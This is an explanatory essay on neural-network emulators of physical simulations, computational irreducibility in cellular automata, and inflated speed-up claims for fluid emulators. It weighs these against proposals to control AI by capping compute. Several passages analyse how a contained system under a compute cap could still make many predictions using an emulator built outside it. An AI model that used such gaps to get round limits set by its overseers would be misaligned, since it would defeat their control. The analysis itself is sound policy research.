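# Learned emulators of physical simulation and the limits of controlling AI by capping compute

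## Simulation, learned emulators and what a prediction costs

A computer simulation calculates how a physical system behaves by applying the equations of physics in many small steps. Forecasters simulate the atmosphere this way, and chemists simulate the motion of molecules. Large simulations require a lot of computation, so researchers often train a neural network on simulation results, or on measurements, until it can predict the outcome directly. Such a network is called a learned emulator or, in much of the technical literature, a surrogate.

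Proteins illustrate the gap in computing time between simulation and learned prediction. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (Jing, Berger and Jaakkola, 2025) estimates that simulating about a microsecond of a protein's motion takes several days on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Networks that predict a protein's folded structure take seconds or minutes on the same sort of chip. They produce only a single snapshot, while a simulation follows the molecule as it moves, but many people want only the snapshot.

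Learned emulators bear on a proposal to control AI by limiting how much computation a powerful system may use. Part of the proposal's appeal is the idea that a machine without enough compute to simulate a storm or a new material cannot work out what either will do. If a network can replace a supercomputer run, limiting a machine's compute may no longer limit what it can work out. Whether it does depends partly on physics, because some processes may allow no shortcut at all, a property known as computational irreducibility. It also depends on who does the computation needed to build a shortcut, and when.

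### Why simulations are expensive

A molecular simulation starts with the position and momentum of every atom, computes the force on each one, advances all the atoms by a very short time step, then recomputes the forces from the new positions. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents to run such simulations, briefly describes the method. The force calculation, repeated at every step, takes most of the computing time. The step is typically about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because it must be a small fraction of the period of the fastest vibration in the system. If the step is too long, the computed energy drifts without bound and the results are useless.

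The computation needed therefore grows in proportion to the length of time simulated. A microsecond takes about 10⁹ steps. A millisecond, the timescale Jing and colleagues give for many of the shape changes biologists care about, takes about 10¹². If simulating a microsecond takes several GPU-days, simulating a millisecond takes several thousand. Extra processors can speed up the work inside each step, but the steps must run in order because each needs the result of the one before.

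Resolution is a steeper expense. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and halving the horizontal spacing doubles the number of cells in two directions, which makes four times as many. The time step has to shrink as well. For a flow in one direction at speed u, with cells of width Δx, the usual stability condition is

Δt ≤ Δx / u

so that nothing crosses more than one cell in a step. Air moving at 50 metres per second crosses a 10-kilometre cell in 200 seconds and a 5-kilometre cell in 100. Four times the cells and twice the steps make eight times the work, the figure that *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) gives for going from a 2-kilometre grid to a 1-kilometre one. Real models can follow this rule quite closely. *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) reports that the cost of one global atmosphere model rose roughly as 1/Δx³ down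 to a spacing of 1.3 kilometres, leaving vertical levels out of the count. By that rule, refining a 25-kilometre grid to 1.3 kilometres multiplies the cost by about 7,000. If the vertical direction has to be refined too, the usual exponent is four, as *A Semi-Implicit All-Mach Numerical Method for Implicit Large Eddy Simulations* (2026) notes for three-dimensional flow, and each doubling of resolution costs sixteen times more.

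The work needed for a simulation also depends on the number of particles, N, but how fast it grows with N depends on the method. In a simulation of matter clustering under gravity, every particle pulls on every other. The obvious method computes a force for each pair, so the work grows as N², and doubling the particles quadruples it. Programmers found faster methods long ago, and these don't use neural networks. *CUBE2* (2025), which presents a code for such simulations, lists methods that treat distant particles in groups or spread the mass over a grid, for which the work grows as N log N, and combinations for which it grows almost in proportion to N. For a million particles, N² is 10¹² and N log N (with logarithms to base 2) is about 2 × 10⁷. The computation needed to simulate a system therefore depends partly on the best method anyone has found, and someone who argues that a calculation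 is out of a machine's reach has to specify the method.

### How an emulator works

An emulator approximates a simulator, which can be written as a function y = f(x). The input x holds whatever the user can vary, such as the shape of a wing and the speed of the air, and the output y is the quantity of interest, such as the drag. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build and use an emulator. The researcher runs the full simulator on a limited set of inputs and records the results. These pairs of inputs and outputs are the training data. A fitting procedure then adjusts the parameters of a function f̂, which takes less computation to run than f, until its outputs closely match the recorded ones. The researcher can then query f̂, which means giving it an input that the simulator never ran and getting a prediction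 at once.

f̂ need not be a neural network, and older statistical methods are still common. Whatever its form, it has only the examples to go on. Palar and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall, particularly when a query lies beyond the range of the training data. The machine-learning term for such a query is "out of distribution".

For example, chip makers polish each layer of a silicon wafer flat by pressing it against a rotating pad, with a thin film of slurry in between. Experiments use up wafers, so Winkler and Stoll (2026), in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, simulated the film instead. They varied the rotation speed, the wafer's position on the pad and the start-up timing, and recorded how the slurry moved over two seconds. They ran 100 simulations, each taking about 11 hours, and trained a network on about 70 of them. The network predicts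 the whole flow from the settings in about a second.

Their best network for this film predicts the entire two seconds at once. Other emulators still work step by step, as a simulation does, but take longer steps. *FlashMD* (2025) describes a network for molecules that takes the current positions and momenta of the atoms and predicts what they will be many femtoseconds later, without computing the states in between. The computation it needs still grows with the length of time it covers, though more slowly than a simulation's, whereas a network that jumps straight to the end has no sequence of steps to compute.

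### The break-even point

An emulator needs compute to run the simulator that produces its training data, to train the network, and to answer each query. Data generation and training happen only once, however many queries follow, and each query adds only a little compute. Using a lot of compute once so that each later prediction needs little is called amortisation. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many predictions people want.

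Let T be the one-off cost of data and training together, s the cost of one simulation and e the cost of one emulator query. Then n predictions cost ns by simulation and T + ne by emulator. The two are equal when ns = T + ne, which gives

**n = T / (s − e)**

The emulator uses less total compute than simulation only above this number of queries. If e is as large as s, it never does. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend that anyone who presents a fast emulator of a physical equation report this number of queries, because a speed ratio alone leaves out the compute used to generate data and train the emulator.

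Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the training data take 2,000 simulations at 1,000 GPU-hours each, training the network takes 10,000 GPU-hours, and each query takes 0.01 GPU-hours. Then T is 2,000,000 + 10,000 = 2,010,000 GPU-hours, s − e is 999.99 GPU-hours, and n is 2,010,000 / 999.99, or about 2,010.

| Predictions wanted | By simulation (GPU-hours) | By emulator, all costs (GPU-hours) |
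|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,010,001 |
| 2,010 | 2,010,000 | 2,010,020 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 2,011,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 2,110,000 |

Each query to this emulator takes 100,000 times less compute than a run of the simulator. But if we include the compute used to build it, the emulator takes about 20 times more compute than the simulator to make 100 predictions, and about 50 times less to make 100,000. The overall saving approaches a factor of 100,000 only after an enormous number of queries.

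The speed of each query has little effect on the break-even point. If each query took 10 GPU-hours, a thousand times as long, n would rise only from 2,010 to 2,030. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern more generally in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*: once an emulator is about ten times faster than the simulator, further speed by itself hardly changes the break-even count. They add that a faster network usually also takes less compute to train. That matters a lot when training makes up most of T, but in the invented example it makes up only 0.5 per cent.

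Huang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on n, the number of predictions an emulator must make to save compute. If each training simulation takes at least as much compute as the simulation the emulator will replace, n must exceed the number of training simulations. For example, an engineer who needs only 500 answers would use less compute by running 500 simulations directly than by running 2,000 to train an emulator.

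In practice, the break-even count is close to this minimum, the size of the training set, when simulations take far longer than training. For the slurry film, Winkler and Stoll spent nearly 800 hours generating data and 0.43 hours training, and the break-even count was about 70, almost exactly the size of the training set. They did not include the time spent searching for the network's design, which would raise the count somewhat. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), on rough surfaces pressed together, used 15,878 training samples and reached break-even at about 15,893 simulations.

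The break-even count also depends on the accuracy that the user demands. *s* should be the least compute that a simulation needs to match the emulator's accuracy, but published comparisons often don't meet this condition. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport on the Lattice and Hohlraum* (2026) reports how much the count can change with the choice of solver. On a test problem about radiation in a cavity, the emulator broke even after about 781 runs when compared with a high-resolution solver, and after roughly 15,322 when compared with a low-resolution one. Accuracy also affects T. In *Deep learning-based prediction of time-resolved adhesive forces in viscoelastic Hertzian contacts* (2026), tighter error targets came with more upfront compute and later break-even points.

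T also depends on whose computation is counted. A team that trains fifty versions of a network to find a good one has to count all fifty, which in the invented example would raise T to 2,500,000 GPU-hours and n to about 2,500. If the 2,000 simulations are already in a public archive, the team only needs compute to train one network and breaks even after about ten queries. A user who downloads the finished emulator uses only e per query and saves compute from the first query.

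### Counting and capping compute

Chips differ in speed, so policymakers count operations rather than GPU-hours. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point is the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the number of operations used once to produce a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model runs. A compute cap limits the operations a system may use, in training or in operation. A cap is a natural fit for a contained system, which is an AI system that its operators run without free access to networks, tools or laboratories. Caps can also apply to whole companies or countries, by law or by agreement.

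In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre called for hard national and international limits on computation, with security features in the hardware to verify them. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his longer essay *Keep the Future Human*, suggests starting with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output of a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which it runs. At that rate, a system would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre concedes that total computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but defends it because inspectors can measure it.

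A cap that counted only the training step could miss most of the compute used to build an emulator. In the invented example, it would miss the 99.5 per cent of one-off compute used for simulations. An appendix to Aguirre's essay, also published by Keep the Future Human, defines training compute to include data preparation and any other computation that fed into the network, so simulations run to produce training data would presumably count.

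A cap on operation alone can rule out simulation while still allowing many emulator queries. Suppose that each GPU in the example performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. One simulation then takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and one query takes 3.6 × 10¹⁶. A contained system with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP could not finish a third of a simulation. It could make about 28,000 queries, provided that somebody outside had already spent about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the emulator, the system had access to it, and the questions resembled those in the training data.

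## What computational irreducibility is and how much of it is proved

An emulator can take less compute than a simulation only if a shorter computation can reach the answer. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has argued since the 1980s that many processes have no such shortcut. His *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) starts from the idea that everything that happens in nature is a computation. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a scientist or an AI can't do more sophisticated computations than a complicated system does on its own. He concludes that nobody can count on a shortcut for predicting such a system, and that finding out what it will do takes some minimum amount of computation. He calls such a process computationally irreducible.

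The principle is a conjecture, and the definition of irreducibility is imprecise. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. They add that Wolfram allows irreducible systems some "superficial reducibility", but that the difference between this and true reducibility is unclear.

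More exactly, a process has a shortcut if some method finds its state after T steps in far fewer than T steps, whatever the starting state, and it is irreducible if no method does. "Far fewer" means a number that grows like log T or a fixed power of it. For a million steps, log T to base 2 is about 20. The method may use many processors at once, as long as their number grows no faster than some power of T. Without that limit, every process would have a shortcut, because a method could use a giant table with an answer for every possible starting state.

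### Rule 90, which has a shortcut

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule fixes the outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. To find one cell's value after T steps by running the rule, a computer needs the values of three cells from the step before, five from the step before that, and so on, for a total of T² updates. Even with a processor for every cell, it needs T steps, one after another.

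Rule 90 sets each cell to the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Write xᵢ for the starting value of cell i and ⊕ for exclusive-or. After one step, cell i holds xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ₊₁. After two steps it holds

(xᵢ₋₂ ⊕ xᵢ) ⊕ (xᵢ ⊕ xᵢ₊₂) = xᵢ₋₂ ⊕ xᵢ₊₂

because any value exclusive-or'd with itself gives 0. Two steps of the rule therefore have the same form as one step, with the neighbours twice as far away. The same cancellation turns two steps into four, four into eight, and so on. After 1,024 steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 1,024 places to either side. One operation replaces 1,048,576 updates.

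Other values of T need a few more jumps. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, a computer can cover 1,000 steps in six jumps, and the cell is the exclusive-or of 64 starting cells. Rule 90's output looks like noise when the starting row is random, so looking complicated is poor evidence that a process is irreducible.

### Rule 110, which probably has none

Rule 110 changes a 0 to a 1 wherever the cell to its right is 1, and changes a 1 to a 0 wherever both neighbours are 1. The rule is universal, meaning that it can run any computer program if given the right starting row. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to encode a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a starting row made of a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side.

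At first the construction seemed to need exponentially more steps than the program it ran. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) reduced the overhead to a polynomial, meaning a fixed power of the program's running time. This implies that predicting T steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. Predicting Rule 110 is in P because T² updates are enough. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the logarithm of that length, which matches the definition of a shortcut given above. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel algorithm can translate every other problem in P into it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a shortcut for it would give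 a shortcut for everything in P, and P and NC would be the same class.

Rule 110 is irreducible in this sense if P ≠ NC. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, note that most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Widely held beliefs about hardness can turn out to be wrong, as one did in 2026.

Even on that assumption, the theorem rules out only enormous savings, and only for the worst starting rows. Some rows are easy to predict. For example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s. The theorem also allows a method that takes √T parallel steps, or any saving by a constant factor.

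Constant-factor speedups are easy to get. For every possible stretch of 24 cells, a programmer can compute the state of the middle eight cells eight steps later and store it in a table. The table has 2²⁴ entries, about 17 million, and takes about two billion updates to build, but each lookup then replaces 64 updates. This is another case of amortisation, here for a rule that probably has no shortcut. The returns diminish quickly, because a table for blocks of 16 cells would replace 256 updates per lookup but need about 280 trillion entries. Still, a 64-fold saving can matter a great deal to a system with a fixed compute budget, and irreducibility as defined here allows it.

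### What can be proved without assumptions

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems are solvable in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but no program can solve them in about n² steps.

The proof builds such a problem from a program D, which takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on the same text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within the limit disagrees with D when given its own text. So no program that fast can do what D does, though D itself needs only somewhat longer than the limit. Therefore no general method running on a single processor can predict every program's outcome in far fewer steps than the program takes. This holds whether or not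 P and NC differ, but it is weaker than irreducibility as defined above, which also rules out shortcuts that use many processors. If P and NC were the same class, every T-step computation would have such a shortcut.

However, D's problem was constructed only for the proof. To apply the theorem to a fluid or a protein, someone would have to show that the physical system can run arbitrary programs without much slowdown, and that the program's output can be read from the quantity people want to predict. Even if someone showed this for a fluid, the result would cover only flows arranged to act as a computer, and there might still be a shortcut for predicting tomorrow's weather.

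Another approach is to try every program of a given size. Wolfram, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. Of the 189 functions they compute for every input, he found eight that no machine of that size can compute faster than in quadratic time. This proves a lower bound, but only for machines that small. As Wolfram points out, a large enough machine could contain a table of answers.

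The same search found a machine that takes up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on a number with n binary digits, or about four million steps for 20 digits, and then returns the number it started with. That result is easy to predict without running the machine, so a process can be very long and still have an easily predicted outcome.

Rule 30 is the best-known candidate for computational irreducibility, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. It updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 when exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces a triangular pattern whose central column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for settling whether the nth value in that column can be computed with less than about n units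 of effort. Running the rule directly takes about n². A hobbyists' page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, still listed the question as open in October 2026.

### Other reasons why prediction fails

Irreducibility differs from chaos, though people often confuse them. Chaos limits prediction because the starting state isn't known precisely enough. For example, one chaotic process starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so a perfect shortcut for T steps is to delete the first T digits. But someone who has measured the starting number to only 30 binary digits knows nothing about the result after 30 steps. They would need a more precise measurement, and more compute would not help. By contrast, when a computer runs a long program, its starting state is known exactly, but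 there may still be no quicker way to learn the output than to let it run.

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The classic example is whether a program will ever stop. By contrast, the state of an automaton after T steps is always decidable, because anyone can run it for T steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably in their longer paper, for lack of a better definition, but the distinction matters for an argument about compute budgets. A budget limits how far a system can run a calculation, while an undecidable problem can't be solved in every case even with unlimited compute.

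NP-hardness usually comes up in search problems, such as finding a starting state that leads to a desired end. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Like P-completeness, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* of Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* discusses running Rule 110 backwards to find whether any starting row meets some extra condition and reaches a given final row in exactly t steps. Aaronson expects this problem to be NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check) for some choice of condition. He also proves that a polynomial-time method solves all but a small fraction of the instances, so the problem could be NP-complete and still be easy in most cases.

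Quantum systems are also hard to simulate because their full descriptions can be very large. A complete description of n particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. An ordinary computer would struggle to store all of them, even before simulating a single time step. The compute required depends on how much of that description the calculation has to use, which is the central issue in calculations about electrons in materials.

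### Predicting an automaton from a blurred view

Physicists rarely want every detail of a system. They describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, and weather forecasters predict averages over grid cells. Replacing a detailed description with a few larger-scale quantities is called coarse-graining. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining can make irreducible automata predictable.

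They grouped the cells into blocks of N and computed what each block does over N steps, using the same kind of table as in the 24-cell example. They then discarded information by merging some of the block values, so that several different blocks counted as the same coarse value. An attempt succeeded only if the coarse cells followed a rule of their own, so that converting the starting row to coarse cells and then running the coarse rule gave exactly the same result as running the original rule and then converting. If blocks with the same coarse value could lead to different coarse results, the attempt failed and they tried another merger or block size.

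The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Twelve of the 16 failures were Rules 30, 45 and 106 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions, which all produce patterns that look random. The other four were Rule 154 and its variants, whose behaviour is simple. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether the failures reflect something deep or just the limited computing power they had.

One success was Rule 146, which also produces apparently random patterns. They used blocks of three and marked a coarse cell 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. This works because, under Rule 146, three 1s in a row require five in a row one step earlier and seven in a row two steps earlier. An unbroken run of 1s therefore shrinks by one cell at each end per step, so its starting length determines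 how long it will last.

That is a correct shortcut through a complicated process, but it gives little information. A solid block of three after three steps requires nine 1s in the starting row, which occur at a given place in a random row with probability 1/512. For a solid block after six steps, the probability is 1/32,768. The coarse forecast soon becomes "no solid blocks" almost everywhere, while the original automaton keeps changing in complicated ways.

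The result for Rule 110 is even weaker. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, though the starting row may contain it. If 01010 counts as 1 and every other block of five as 0, the coarse cells all become 0 after one coarse step and stay there. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this predictable behaviour "trivial", and Rule 110 is their only example among the 256 rules where the original was known to be irreducible and the coarse version was easy to predict. Their figure of 240 also includes every rule with a coarse version, even if that version is hard to predict.

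Their longer paper argues that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. If so, coarse rules are nearly always available, but a user has to check separately whether the coarse cells keep the information that matters.

### Neural networks as shortcut finders

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for exact coarse rules, but a neural network can learn approximate ones. Wolfram tried this in 2024 by training a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton 64 cells wide. The network was given the first half of each pattern and had to predict the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere its output was often "vaguely right" but wrong in detail, and the errors grew as the pattern went on. More training improved the results, but the improvement seemed to level off.

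Wolfram ran a similar test on three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He gave a simpler network the starting positions and velocities and had it predict the whole trajectories. This network also handled the simple cases but did worse as the paths became more complicated. Wolfram takes this as further evidence that the three-body problem is full of irreducibility, and says that sensitivity to the starting conditions is not the main issue.

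This seems too strong. A network that succeeds has demonstrated a shortcut, at least for cases like those in the test, but a network may fail just because it had the wrong design or too little training. Rule 90 would make a useful control because it has a known shortcut that a network might miss. The shortcut can be an exclusive-or of many cells (32 after 31 steps), and neural networks are notoriously poor at learning such functions from examples.

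The automaton experiment also didn't test whether a network can save compute, because the network used about 200 times as many operations as the process it was supposed to shortcut. Running the rule on a patch of 64 cells by 64 steps takes at most 4,096 updates, while a single pass through a network with 800,000 parameters takes at least 800,000 multiplications. Wolfram writes that future engineering improvements could conceivably change even the "big-picture" conclusions he draws from his experiments.

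Despite these failures, Wolfram is fairly optimistic about AI in science because he thinks every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that take little effort to predict. He suggests that neural networks that predict protein structures have found some. His claim of infinitely many pockets is easy to accept in a weak sense. For example, the absence of 01010 from Rule 110 is a pocket, and so is the absence of each of the infinitely many longer patterns that contain it. But knowing that such pockets exist does little to help someone answer a particular question. Wolfram concedes that it is unclear at the outset how much the pockets matter for things people care about, or how well neural networks can find them.

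### A property of the system or of the question?

All of this makes it doubtful that "irreducible" describes a system, since the difficulty of predicting a system can depend on the question asked about it. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, studied an automaton on a square grid in which a cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and never switches off. Predicting it for a finite time is P-complete. Whether a finite pattern grows forever is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in P. Its long-term behaviour from a repeating background is undecidable. But predicting whether a cell that is on now will still be on in a million steps takes no work, since cells never switch off.

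If a system counts as irreducible when at least one question about it has no shortcut, then any system that could contain a computer qualifies. We could not then infer from the label whether a given prediction requires a lot of computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility "is not a good measure of physical complexity", and they would rather classify systems by the kind of blurring needed to make them predictable. Wolfram's best reply is that scientists can't always choose convenient questions, because nature or practical needs force certain ones on them. That is true, but it means we have to assess irreducibility for each question rather than for the system as a whole.

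Some things about an office are much easier to predict than others. The path of each air molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions (*Prediction*, 2010), but the air pressure an hour from now is easy to estimate from the temperature and volume. If there is a laptop on the desk, there may be no shortcut to predicting what its screen will show in an hour.

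## Whether emulators of fluid flow are really faster

Theory doesn't settle whether there is a shortcut for predicting the flow of air past a car, so the evidence comes from timing emulators against simulators. Published studies often report that emulators are a hundred or a thousand times faster. Of the speed-ups that researchers have rechecked using comparisons that are fair to the simulator, most shrank a great deal and some vanished.

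### Why turbulence is expensive

Fluid simulations solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid. A parcel speeds up or slows down because of pressure differences across it, viscosity (internal friction), which pulls it towards the speed of its neighbours, and outside forces such as gravity. The equations are hard to solve because each parcel also carries its momentum with it as it moves. In a fast flow, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until they are small enough for viscosity to stop them.

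The Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, measures the strength of this effect relative to viscosity for a flow with typical speed U and size L in a fluid of viscosity ν. The largest eddies are wider than the smallest by a factor of roughly Re^(3/4), according to *Generative AI in Turbulence* (Biferale and Buzzicotti, 2026). A grid that captures both needs that many cells in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total. That is about 3 × 10¹³ cells at a Reynolds number of 10⁶, which is typical of turbines and compressors, and about 3 × 10²² for the atmosphere, at 10¹⁰. The time step has to shrink along with the cells, so the total work grows roughly as Re³.

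Engineers usually don't compute the small eddies. Large-eddy simulation computes the large ones and uses a formula for the effect of the rest. The Smagorinsky model is one of the most widely used of these formulas, according to *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence* (2025). It treats the missing eddies as extra viscosity, which is higher where the flow shears faster. Car designers often go further and compute only the average flow. These methods are approximate forms of coarse-graining, and they existed long before neural networks became popular. An emulator is only useful if it beats them, which is much harder than beating a simulation that resolves every eddy.

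### Neural operators and learned corrections

A neural operator is a network that takes in a whole field, such as the velocity at every point, and returns another field, such as the velocity one second later. The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, describe a modified version:

1. The network expands the values at each grid point into a longer list of numbers, 64 in their tests.
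2. A Fourier transform rewrites the field as a sum of waves. The network keeps only the longer waves (1,089 of them in the two-dimensional tests), multiplies each one's coefficients by a learned matrix, and transforms back.
3. It adds a local term computed from the values and slopes at each point, and applies a fixed nonlinear function.
4. After four to six rounds of steps 2 and 3, it converts the 64 numbers at each point into the prediction.

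A wave extends across the whole domain, so every point can influence every other in a single round, which lets the network take longer time steps. On a 128 × 128 grid, the simulator that Huang and Stuart used takes 256 steps to cover one unit of time, and the network covers it in one pass.

A learned correction keeps the simulator but runs it on a coarse grid. At each step, a network adjusts the result towards what a fine-grid simulation would have given. These adjustments change the network's later inputs, so it may become unstable unless developers train it while it runs inside the simulator. Huang and colleagues, a separate group, think this approach has the strongest evidence of the methods that mix simulation and learning, partly because the simulator still enforces the physics and makes failures easier to notice.

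In a prominent 2021 example, Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues used a neural network to correct a simulator. The corrected simulator was as accurate as an ordinary one on a grid 8 to 10 times finer in each direction, and it ran 40 to 80 times faster. In two dimensions, a grid ten times coarser needs about 1,000 times fewer cell updates, so the network's arithmetic presumably offset most of that saving.

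### The review of 82 papers

McGreivy and Hakim, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, tried to find every paper up to 1 April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They found 82. The learned method was faster in 76 of them and slower in four, and the results were similar or mixed in the other two.

They then applied two rules to the 76. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any simulator can run faster on a coarser grid, so a rough emulator should be compared with a rough simulation. By the scaling in the first section, going from a 256 × 256 grid to a 64 × 64 grid cuts the work about 64-fold. If a paper times its emulator against the finer grid when the coarser one would have been accurate enough, it overstates the speedup by a factor of about 64. McGreivy and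 Hakim point out that this sort of comparison can make a method look orders of magnitude faster than the same method on a finer grid.

The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the same problem. Solvers for the same equation can differ in speed by factors of hundreds, and the best choice depends on the details of the problem. For instance, a method that handles shock waves may be a poor choice for a smooth flow.

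Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79 per cent, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. The count was fairly lenient, since McGreivy and Hakim gave a paper a pass on any rule they were unsure about. They also wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. In six of the replies, the authors disagreed with the verdicts. McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result of the correspondence. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

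### What happened to the large speed-ups

McGreivy and Hakim also reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger solvers. In nine, the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the one in the paper. In seven, it beat the learned method.

The original paper on the Fourier neural operator reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times on two-dimensional flow. It compared a simulator on a 256 × 256 grid with a network that worked with 64 × 64 fields. McGreivy and Hakim used a solver that stores a small polynomial in each cell instead of a single value, and found that a 7 × 7 grid was accurate enough, which reduced the stored numbers from 65,536 to 392. The network, running on a GPU, was still seven times faster than this solver on a laptop's CPU. That speedup is useful, though the difference in hardware probably accounts for some of it.

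Kochkov's 80-fold gain became a slight loss when the comparison used a better solver. The original comparison used a finite-volume solver, which tracks the average flow in each cell. The test problem was a smooth flow in a box whose opposite edges join up, and a spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, is much better for such problems. On a graphics chip, it ran more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume code. Kochkov's team later found much the same with its own strong solver. However, spectral solvers need a simple domain, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from learned corrections in a flow around a car.

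The third case applied DeepONet, another kind of neural operator, to the one-dimensional advection equation, which describes a pattern drifting along with a current. The original solver used 100 grid points and took 9 milliseconds, while McGreivy and Hakim solved the problem with 13 cells in 0.06 milliseconds. Their faster solver turned DeepONet's 24-fold speed advantage into a tenfold disadvantage. If the current is steady and uniform, the problem doesn't need a neural network, because the exact solution is the starting pattern moved downstream.

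Biased reporting adds to the distortion. In a sample of 232 abstracts that gave experimental results, 220 mentioned only successes and none mentioned only failures. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to fit the equation itself. Specialists know these networks are slower than standard solvers at this kind of task, but only five of the 60 abstracts mentioned relative speed. Among papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 of 76 abstracts mentioned it.

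The review covers only "forward" problems, in which the starting state and boundaries are known and the task is to compute the flow. It leaves out large-eddy simulation, averaged flow, weather and climate, which include much of the work that would benefit most from a faster method. The replications were mostly of simple one- and two-dimensional problems. A weak comparison also shows only that a paper failed to prove its claim. Most of the 60 emulators were never compared with a strong solver, so some may really be faster.

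### Fair tests in 2026

Huang and Stuart compared neural operators with well-chosen simulators at equal error. They left out the compute needed for data and training, which favored the operators. The three test problems were water seeping through porous rock, two-dimensional turbulent flow, and the air pressure on the surface of a car.

| Problem | Running time at moderate accuracy | Operations at equal error |
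|---|---|---|
| Water in porous rock | Network slightly faster on an ordinary processor, about 10 times faster again on a graphics chip | Network needs many more |
| Two-dimensional flow | Network about 10 times faster | No clear advantage |
| Pressure on a car | Network much faster | Network needs fewer than the large simulation |

In all three cases, the networks were faster when the user could accept a moderate error, but the simulators were better at high accuracy because the networks stopped improving. In the porous-rock test, the trend that Huang and Stuart fitted implies that halving the network's error would take about ten times as many training examples, and even that trend was flattening out. Halving the simulator's error took about 3.5 times as much computation per run.

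Compute caps count operations, so an emulator that saves only time doesn't help a system stay under one. In the two-dimensional flow test, the network was faster because it replaced a long sequence of steps with one large calculation that a chip can spread over many processors, but the total arithmetic was about the same. Of these emulators, only the car one would help a system stay under a cap, because the flow network would save few operations and the porous-rock emulator would use more.

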